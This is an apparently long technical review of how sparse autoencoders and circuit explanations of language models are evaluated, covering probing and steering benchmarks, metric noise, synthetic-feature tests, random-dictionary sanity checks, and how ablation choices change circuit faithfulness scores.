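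The other possible cause was spurious latents. To test this, the team asked a language model to rank the latents in a probe by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem was that even relevant latents failed to generalise.

An earlier Anthropic report found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this result may have depended on the report's single dataset or on a weak baseline. They had used only the final token in their own experiments, while the report used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When they adopted the report's approach, SAE probes outperformed the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When they then improved the baseline comparably, using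 a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, that share fell to 8.7%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes on SAE latents could detect harmful intent in users' prompts out of distribution, using new jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals). The team had hoped, as Kantamneni and Engels had, that sparse probes would be less prone to spurious correlations. But the SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed almost perfectly. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

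These comparisons provide little evidence about whether loss recovered ranks SAEs well, but one result suggests that it does. When Kantamneni and Engels's team varied the L0 of the Gemma Scope SAEs, those with the highest L0 made the best probes, while dictionary size mattered little. Higher L0 usually means better reconstruction, so choosing SAEs by a reconstruction score would have picked the best ones for probing.

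### Steering and concept detection

Steering means changing a model's output by changing its activations as it writes. With an SAE, one can add the direction of a single latent, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and check whether the answer mentions the bridge. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this method with other ways of controlling Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of two layers in each model, they sampled 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

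For each concept, a language model wrote training and test passages. Some test passages used a word related to the concept in a different sense, so that a method couldn't succeed just by spotting words. In the detection task, each method had to say whether a passage contained the concept. In the steering task, the model responded to ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language-model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that lacked the concept got 0 even if it was fluent and on topic.

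The results below are averages over the four layers. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1 is a method from the same paper that learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
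|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The SAE's poor detection seems to come mostly from the descriptions of its latents. When Wu and colleagues instead used the 144 labelled training passages to find the latent that best detected each concept, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained a latent that worked, but it was not the one whose description matched the concept. But a classifier that counts words does almost as well as the latents chosen this way, and choosing them this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract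 concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor performance.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal based on better descriptions of SAE latents. They matched the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs with tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. A latent that fires on many tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others gets the label "baseball". They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and steered Gemma 2 9B with them, choosing the steering strength separately for each latent. In several forums the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in the earlier benchmark, but still below prompting.

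The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts, while the SAEs were tested on new labels that are probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, and a LoRA trained on them might have improved too. The test kept only the 50 best matches, so the result applies to latents with unusually clear labels and is weaker evidence about whether an SAE has a usable latent for a concept someone needs. But random descriptions from the older set gave poor results in the same test, much as Wu and Arora's team had found, and the steered answers expressed the intended concept nearly as well as the prompted ones did. The original benchmark therefore underestimated what SAE latents can do when they are labelled well.

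Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with low and high L0 worked about equally well for steering, although earlier work had linked low L0 to better steering. They describe steering with latents as "controlled" damage to the model and don't recommend it for production, where prompting is simpler. They consider it useful for research because steering with a latent is a causal test of its label.

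SAEs have outperformed baselines in some comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which ablating SAE latents was more effective than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce. They note that each such success comes from a study of a single example, and that the baselines varied in rigour.

### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

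In each of these comparisons with a baseline, a researcher names a concept in advance and supplies data about it. Ordinary probes and difference in means are designed for that situation and can't be used without a chosen concept, whereas an SAE produces its dictionary without labels. Defenders of SAEs therefore argue that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering concepts that researchers didn't know to test for.

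A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post made this argument with an imaginary perfect SAE, which has no reconstruction error and one clear latent for every feature the model represents. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for understanding how the model computes its answers. It might still do worse than an ordinary probe on the probing test, because some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, may not correspond to any small set of features at the layer tested. An ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weakly related directions, while the SAE probe is limited to 128 latents. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point in their paper, writing that even the model's "true" representations might give a probe only a mild advantage.

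A commenter in the same thread accepted that the probing results matter little to someone who wants only unsupervised discovery, but still counted them against SAEs. The commenter argued that if SAE latents capture the concepts a model uses but not the ones people want to detect, they are less useful for practical work than many had hoped. This seems right to me, but the strength of the argument for using SAEs for discovery depends on whether they find things that other methods miss.

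In the probing study, one latent fired on sentences labelled grammatical in a standard dataset, but many of them turned out to be ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with about 25% of the original labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a logistic regression probe did. Another latent, which fires mainly on full stops, separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

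The team later reproduced both findings without an SAE. Logistic regression picked out many of the same mislabelled sentences, and running the human-or-AI probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text showed that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they already knew what to look for from the SAE, which makes a baseline easier to find. Subhash and Josh add that the SAE route was considerably easier, since public tools already provide descriptions of the latents. They also expect the baseline to miss a spurious feature that is only the second or third most important in a dataset, because an ordinary probe gives a single direction, while an SAE probe can be split into separate latents.

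Neither example compares SAEs with different reconstruction scores, so we can't tell from them whether loss recovered would help anyone choose an SAE for discovery. Subhash and Josh suggest a benchmark with many interpretability problems and a short time limit, where SAEs might win because their ready-made latents are quick to work with.

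## How reliable are the practical benchmarks themselves?

Loss recovered agrees only loosely with the practical tests in *SAEBench*. This is some evidence that it is a poor guide to usefulness, but noise in the task scores would weaken the agreement even if loss recovered were an excellent guide. If the same SAE scores 0.30 on one run of a benchmark and 0.40 on the next, no proxy can closely predict the score from a single run.

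A score's reliability is the share of its variation across SAEs that comes from real differences between them. The rest is noise. Noise widens the spread of both scores, but if the two sources of noise are unrelated it adds nothing to what the scores have in common. The correlation therefore shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the proxy × reliability of the task score)

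Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the proxy's reliability is 0.95 and the task score's is 0.2. The observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.19, or about 0.35. Even a perfect relationship would show up as only 0.44. (The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for Spearman's.)

Reliability also depends on how much the SAEs being compared really differ. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the real differences have a variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.2. On the same benchmark, a more varied set of SAEs whose real differences have a variance of 4 raises reliability to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.70. A benchmark may therefore be reliable enough to distinguish an old SAE design from a new one, but useless for choosing between two settings of the same design.

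### Repeated runs on one SAE

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six *SAEBench* metrics to find out how noisy they are. He left out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault. One of the six is a newer version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

He first ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE never changed, so all the variation is noise. The last column gives how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. This is 3.93 times the standard deviation.

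| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, original, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
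| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With 20 latents zeroed, as in the main *SAEBench* results, this SAE's average TPP score is 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.063, more than the average score itself, for a single run to detect the difference. Chanin found broadly the same pattern on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the other metrics vary little enough between runs that a single run can detect a moderate difference.

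### Scores during training

Chanin then trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, for 1.5 billion tokens each, and scored them at 28 checkpoints. With 500 latents zeroed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on. TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever 50 or more latents were zeroed. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when only ten were zeroed.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad metric, since it implies that training makes an SAE worse. That is reasonable for a general measure of quality, but risky when the question is whether reconstruction tracks usefulness. SAE training minimises reconstruction error, so discarding every test on which scores fall with longer training would also discard some tests whose results differ from reconstruction quality for good reasons. The falls could in principle reflect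 real damage, such as concepts spreading over more latents.

He also compared how clearly each metric separates the four SAEs, by dividing the spread between their average scores by the variation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for squared reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for the best practical test (probing on 113 datasets), and 1.8 for automated interpretability. For SCR, it was 3.5 to 3.9 with up to 20 latents zeroed, and about 1.5 with 50 or more. Squared error separates the SAEs much more clearly than the other metrics, but that doesn't show that it measures anything useful.

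The harder test used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they trained at each step, with three training runs of each. For 27 of the 34 scores Chanin examined, this setting accounted for 20% or less of the variance. The rest came from random differences between training runs and from changes between checkpoints. The setting accounted for 16% of the variance in the measure based on next-token loss and 9% in SCR with ten latents. If we treat these shares as reliabilities, a perfect relationship between the two scores would appear as a correlation of √(0.16 × 0.09), or 0.12. This estimate is rough because the shares count steady improvement during training as noise, and because random variation in a training run can affect both scores.

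The metrics also agree with one another less when the SAEs are similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs and 0.08 on the four similar ones, where sparse probing with one latent was negatively correlated with sparse probing with ten (−0.4). Each ranking covers only four SAEs, so single correlations mean little. Noise explains part of the drop, but the metrics may also measure different things, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

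### Synthetic activations with known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Checking for this requires knowing an SAE's true quality, which isn't possible with a real language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generate artificial activations from features they choose.

The true features are 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, pushed slightly apart. The most common are set to fire about 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%. Most of the features (10,880) form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and two children of the same parent never fire together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Across the whole set, some features also tend to fire together. To make one activation, the generator picks which features fire (about 34 on average), gives each a strength, and adds up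 the scaled directions and a constant offset. The SAE is trained only on these activations.

Two scores then compare the trained SAE with the true features. The direction score pairs latents with true features to match their directions as closely as possible, then averages the pairs' cosine similarities. The firing score (an F1 score) measures whether each latent fires when its feature does. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than there are features, because SAEs for real models probably also have too few.

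In this setting, ranking SAE designs by reconstruction puts some in the wrong order, and task noise cannot be the cause. Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction and firing scores despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance but scored poorly on both. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less accurately.

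Chanin used this data to test the benchmarks. He trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 levels) and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The probing tasks included combinations of features, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 are both firing. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the direction score.

| Test | Correlation with direction score |
|---|---|
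| Probing for combinations of features within the SAE's range, 16 latents | +0.87 |
| Probing for combinations partly outside its range, 16 latents | +0.82 |
| Probing for a single feature within its range, 16 latents | +0.49 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | +0.65 |
| SCR, 100 latents zeroed | −0.15 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 |

"Within range" means among the 4,096 most frequent features, which Chanin assumes an SAE of this size roughly learns. Probing for a single feature does worse because almost every SAE scores above 0.99, even though the SAEs' direction scores run from 0.56 to 0.79.

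He also built a perfect dictionary from the true features. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents zeroed. This may be because a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted feature in one or two latents, so zeroing ten also removes other features.

Chanin recommends avoiding both TPP and SCR. The case against SCR is strong when many latents are zeroed, but with ten zeroed its correlation is +0.65, about as good as the +0.70 for probing for a single feature with one latent. Chanin also reports that the ten-latent SCR correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and with so few, large correlations often arise by chance.

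TPP and SCR can also detect a fault that sparse probing cannot. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent still fired on the right tokens but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Such an SAE is useless for steering. The shuffle barely changed its sparse probing score, from 0.858 to 0.857, and its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. But SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290.

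### From synthetic features to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has, how strongly those features are correlated, or whether they are all linear directions, as they are in the synthetic data. Automated interpretability and RAVEL can't be tested on this data, because its features have no meaning that could be described in words.

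Their main argument that the results carry over to real models is that the synthetic data reproduces patterns seen in those models. One pattern is that Matryoshka SAEs do well on *SAEBench* despite poor reconstruction. It is slightly circular to validate the data with this pattern and then use the data to judge *SAEBench*, although other patterns, such as SAEs performing worse than supervised probes, don't depend on the two suspect metrics.

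A latent whose direction matches a true feature also doesn't necessarily track that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found latents in a toy model that matched a true feature's direction almost exactly but never fired when the feature was present. This happened for 2 of 22 recovered features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poor one. It can happen when two features point in opposite directions, because the usual comparison ignores the sign and counts one latent as a match for both. The direction score in *SynthSAEBench* also ignores the sign, though exact opposites should be rare among its random directions. The firing score would detect the problem, but scores from probing for combinations correlate less closely with it, at about 0.5.

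### Partly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asks whether an SAE has to learn anything to score well on these tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs beside versions with random parts. One version keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values ("frozen decoder"), and another does the same for the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. A third, the "soft-frozen decoder", lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160 and three training runs each:

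| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't be used to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. For probing, they suggest that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any concept by chance.

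The claim that random dictionaries "match" trained ones is slightly overstated. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on RAVEL, but no single version matches it on everything. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 RAVEL comparisons.

Training could also turn the soft-frozen version's latents a long way towards real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6), while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This is possible even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen directions have almost no chance of lying close to a given true feature's direction at a cosine of 0.8.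 The frozen decoder's directions cannot move at all, and its RAVEL score is clearly lower.

On the Llama layer and the later Gemma layer, by contrast, the scores are close because neither the trained nor the partly random SAEs edited facts well. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would leave all the other facts intact. On these layers, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and partly random ones about 0.48 to 0.52.

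These high floors leave little room for real improvements to raise scores on the practical tests, which makes the tests less reliable. As with the Matryoshka variants, reconstruction was more sensitive than the practical tests, since explained variance distinguished trained from partly random SAEs every time.

### The Matryoshka case without TPP and SCR

Matryoshka SAEs were the main evidence that reconstruction scores rank good designs wrongly. They led on five metrics, and if TPP and SCR are dropped, three remain: absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

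The absorption result is the strongest of these, because Jin and colleagues' repeated training runs also favoured Matryoshka over BatchTopK by a wide margin. But absorption is a fault in the dictionary, and someone still has to show how much it matters for a given task. RAVEL is closer to a practical task and has little noise, but nobody has checked it against known features, and a soft-frozen dictionary can score as well on it as a trained one. The lead in sparse probing was already doubtful.

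The synthetic evidence is mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, after they adapted the training to reduce the number of latents that almost never fire. Korznikov and colleagues ran SAEs on the same synthetic model and found that Matryoshka recovered features worst of four designs. At an L0 of 20, it scored 0.309 and TopK scored 0.644. The two studies used different recovery measures and training settings, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but Matryoshka's advantage may depend on how it is trained.

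Discarding SCR entirely may also go too far. For the SAE in Chanin's repeated runs, the smallest reliable gap with 20 latents zeroed is about 12% of the score, so run-to-run noise alone is unlikely to explain Matryoshka's lead of 30–40%. In his synthetic tests, SCR still rose with true quality at 20 latents, and this relationship reversed only when more latents were zeroed. TPP provides much weaker evidence because of its noise at that 20-latent setting.

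There is therefore good evidence that Matryoshka SAEs keep broad concepts intact with only slightly worse reconstruction. The evidence that this makes them more useful in practice is weaker than their wins on five of eight metrics suggested. The evidence on dictionary size is also weaker, because without SCR, only absorption supports the reversal found for larger dictionaries.

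## Circuit faithfulness under ablation, and how the choice of ablation changes the score

The choice of ablation can change how faithfulness ranks circuits. A circuit takes input from whatever replaces the rest of the model, so a different replacement can raise one circuit's score and lower another's. The choice of ablation doesn't change how loss recovered ranks the SAEs at a layer.

### The IOI circuit and its 87%

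*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) builds the IOI circuit from 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. In the sentence about Mary and John, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this to turn the attention of "name mover" heads away from John, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains "negative" name movers, which lower the correct name's score, and backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are ablated.

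They measured the logit difference, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The full model averaged 3.56 on prompts from fifteen templates, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". With all heads outside the circuit ablated, the average was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

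The test was lenient in that Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. All of the model's MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each token's vector separately, kept running whether or not the explanation covered them.

The score was also higher for a simpler circuit that predicts the model's behaviour less well. This circuit, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers, came within about 0.1 of the full model, recovering roughly 97% of its performance. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers in the model, performance dropped by only 5%, because the backups took over. Anyone relying on the simpler circuit would have expected performance to collapse. The larger circuit isn't complete either. A search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the model differently found a gap of up to 3.09, compared with the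 full model's original 3.56.

### The normalised score

Most later work uses a normalised version of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(model) − m(all ablated))

Here m is a measure of performance, usually the average logit difference, and "all ablated" means the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it matches the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. A score above 1 means the circuit outperforms the full model, and a negative score means it does worse than the fully ablated one (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 2026). The 87% for the IOI circuit is the ratio m(circuit) / m(model), which equals the normalised score when m(all ablated) is 0.

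Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.0. A researcher first replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over prompts that contain unrelated names. These averages carry no information about whether Mary or John is right, so the floor is 0. The circuit's logit difference is 2.7, so it scores 90%.

The researcher then takes the replacements from a prompt with the roles swapped: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer to this prompt is "John". If every activation comes from it, the model answers as it would to that prompt, and the logit difference is −3.0. If only the activations outside the circuit come from it, they still favour John, and the logit difference is only 1.5.

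| Replacement | Model | Circuit | All ablated | Normalised score | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over unrelated names | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Swapped prompt | 3.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 | 75% | 50% |

The gap between 75% and 50% is only a difference of scale, so for a given model, set of prompts and ablation, the two formulas always rank circuits in the same order. Changing the replacement is more serious because it can change the ranking. Suppose a rival circuit reaches 2.5 with averages and 2.0 with the swapped prompt. It scores 83% both times, worse than the original circuit in one test and better in the other.

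### What each kind of ablation leaves behind

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any part that is the same on every input, which later layers may depend on. In a 2024 blog post, Niels and Iván describe a toy network in which one node does the task while two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit containing only the working node and the −1 node fails if the missing node is set to zero, because the sum is off by one, but it works perfectly if the missing node's value comes from another input, because that value is still +1. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for a similar reason, and because the results were noisy.

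Some researchers instead add random noise to the input token embeddings and use the resulting activations. Like zeros, noise can push activations far outside their usual range.

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across a reference set of prompts and removes whatever varies, so its effect depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues used prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and averaged separately for each template. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, the averaged activations would still have indicated that a name was repeated, because every such prompt repeats one.

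Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on one other input, often a counterfactual prompt that closely resembles the original but has a different answer. The model really does produce each replacement value, but it may never produce the combination of values from the two prompts. A counterfactual can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas mean ablation would only remove the evidence for the right one.

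Some ablation methods are stricter tests than others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but acknowledges that this is a weaker test than the resampling in causal scrubbing, which was much harder to satisfy in early experiments. It also notes the standard objections that mean ablation can put the model in a state it never normally reaches and removes variation the model may depend on.

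### Three published circuits, scored again

How much do these choices matter for real circuits? Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that a researcher makes when ablating:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads, neurons or SAE latents;
- whether to ablate components (nodes), connections between them (edges) or whole paths from input to output;
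- which replacement value to use;
- whether to ablate at every token position or respect the positions named in the explanation;
- whether to damage a run on the normal prompt or to repair a run on a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then rescored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, including those the explanation omits. Ablating edges gave much higher scores. With the token positions the explanation specifies, the setting closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, the median score was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at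 every token position also lowered the score, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and the original study had used only about seven per template. The score was higher when the correct name came second in the sentence than when it came first.

The docstring circuit is supposed to explain how a four-layer transformer without MLP layers predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The original study tested the circuit by resampling node activations. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, replacing activations with their averages gave a much better score than resampling them, so the original researchers' trust in the circuit might have depended on which method they tried. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions lowered the scores considerably,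 which suggests that it performs important computation at positions the explanation left out.

In their third case, Pythia 2.8B has to identify which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left it right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Resampling took both the ablated model and the circuit to 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and supplied a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the original work, whose goal was to find where the model recalls the fact rather than to describe a full circuit.

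These results are less damaging to faithfulness scores than the paper's title suggests, because some of the choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified by edges should be tested on edges, and one specified by token positions should be tested at those positions. Averaging over too few prompts causes a sampling error that more prompts would fix. The replacement value is harder to choose because the right choice depends on the question.

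The choice of ablation can change which connections a circuit needs. Tracr, a tool that compiles a simple program into the weights of a tiny transformer, makes it possible to show this in a model whose correct algorithm is known. In one example, the program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to the second attention layer carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the circuit can omit the connection, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection.

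An earlier study tested three search algorithms based on resampling by comparing their results with the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the resampling circuit instead and made all three work on edges, each recovered that circuit perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For IOI, zero ablation tests whether the circuit includes the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next. Ablating with averages over similar prompts already provides that information, so it tests only whether the circuit picks the right name.

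Later papers use different ablations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resample ablation and measures faithfulness by KL divergence. Faithfulness scores therefore can't be compared across these papers.

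Some conclusions hold when the ablation changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding the backup heads in the IOI circuit, using zeros, averages, resampling and random noise as replacements. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. The paper's method, which accounts for other heads being ablated, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four. A ranking is much more believable when several replacements produce it.

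### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish deletion and spoofing as two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt a model. Deletion removes information the model needed, so the damage shows that the component matters. Spoofing adds misleading information, such as an activation that makes the model treat a sentence about Mary as one about Naomi, or one that conflicts with the rest of the model's computation. When spoofing lowers a score, the explanation is penalised for an effect of the test.

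Their solution is to use the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, full model)

The average runs over prompts for the task, and L measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The same a* replaces the component's activation on every prompt, so it carries no information about the particular input. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

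Zeros, averages and activations from randomly chosen prompts are all independent of the current input, and no such replacement does less expected damage than a*. This is because a random replacement's expected damage is the average of the damage done by each value it might take, and each of those values does at least as much damage as a*. Any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing.

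This extra damage turned out to be large. For a typical attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, zeros did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, resampling between five and six times, and averages three times. For whole circuits with 1,000 edges, optimal ablation permitted circuits with a loss gap 32% lower than counterfactual replacement did, 62% lower than averages and 88% lower than resampling from random prompts. (The loss gap here is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.)

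Li and Janson take the small gaps as evidence that a few edges explain more of the behaviour than people had thought. But optimal ablation gives the lowest gap for any component by construction, so a lower gap can't by itself show that the measurement is better. Their comparison with hand-built circuits is more informative. When they judged the hand-built IOI circuit by optimal ablation, the best circuit their search found at the same size had a gap only 29% lower. With the other ablations, smaller circuits had gaps 84–85% lower. If the hand-built circuit contains roughly the right parts, optimal ablation is the only one of the four methods whose scores reflect that. The assumption is reasonable for such a carefully studied circuit, although Wang and colleagues' own tests found that it was missing some parts.

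Optimal ablation is a good measure of how closely the model could match its normal predictions without any information from the ablated component. It also works for tasks where nobody can construct a sensible counterfactual prompt. However, it depends on the choice of task prompts and L, and the constants have to be fitted again for every candidate circuit, which takes too much compute for large models.

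Optimal ablation uses the most lenient replacement, which is the fairest way to measure whether information is needed but a poor way to find out what an explanation has missed. In the network with two copying nodes, A and B, it would set the excluded node to 0, since that does no damage, and the incomplete circuits {A} and {B} would both get full scores. Those scores would not show what happens when A is forced to 1.

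### Prompts that cancel out

Even with the ablation fixed, the score is normally an average over prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.0 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 4.5 on one and 1.5 on the other. The circuit's average is also 3.0, so its faithfulness is 100%, even though its logit difference is off by 50% on each prompt.

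Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's average faithfulness score was reasonable, but many individual prompts scored far from 100%, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. They suggest that the circuit is at least partly tuned so that scores above and below 100% cancel out in the average, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The score then depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose that with a floor of 0, the model and the circuit both reach 4.0 on one prompt, while on another the model reaches 0.01 and the circuit 0.51. Averaging first gives 2.255 / 2.005, or 112%. Dividing first gives 100% and 5,100%, which average to 2,600%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher.

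The second prompt in the example has a huge score because the denominator is almost zero, even though the circuit's error is only 0.5. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that near-zero denominators explain most of the extreme scores. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's score and 1. They first ruled out another explanation, that a circuit chosen to suit the average prompt fits some prompts badly, by searching for a separate circuit for each prompt. The scores still varied widely. In one set of prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, most circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one had an unfaithfulness of 20. For the same prompt, unfaithfulness was only 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 with some larger circuits.

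The extreme scores occurred mostly on prompts where the full model's output hardly changed between the corrupted prompt and the real one, which made the denominator small. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing, it instead tended to be larger on prompts where the model responded strongly. Both trends held across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

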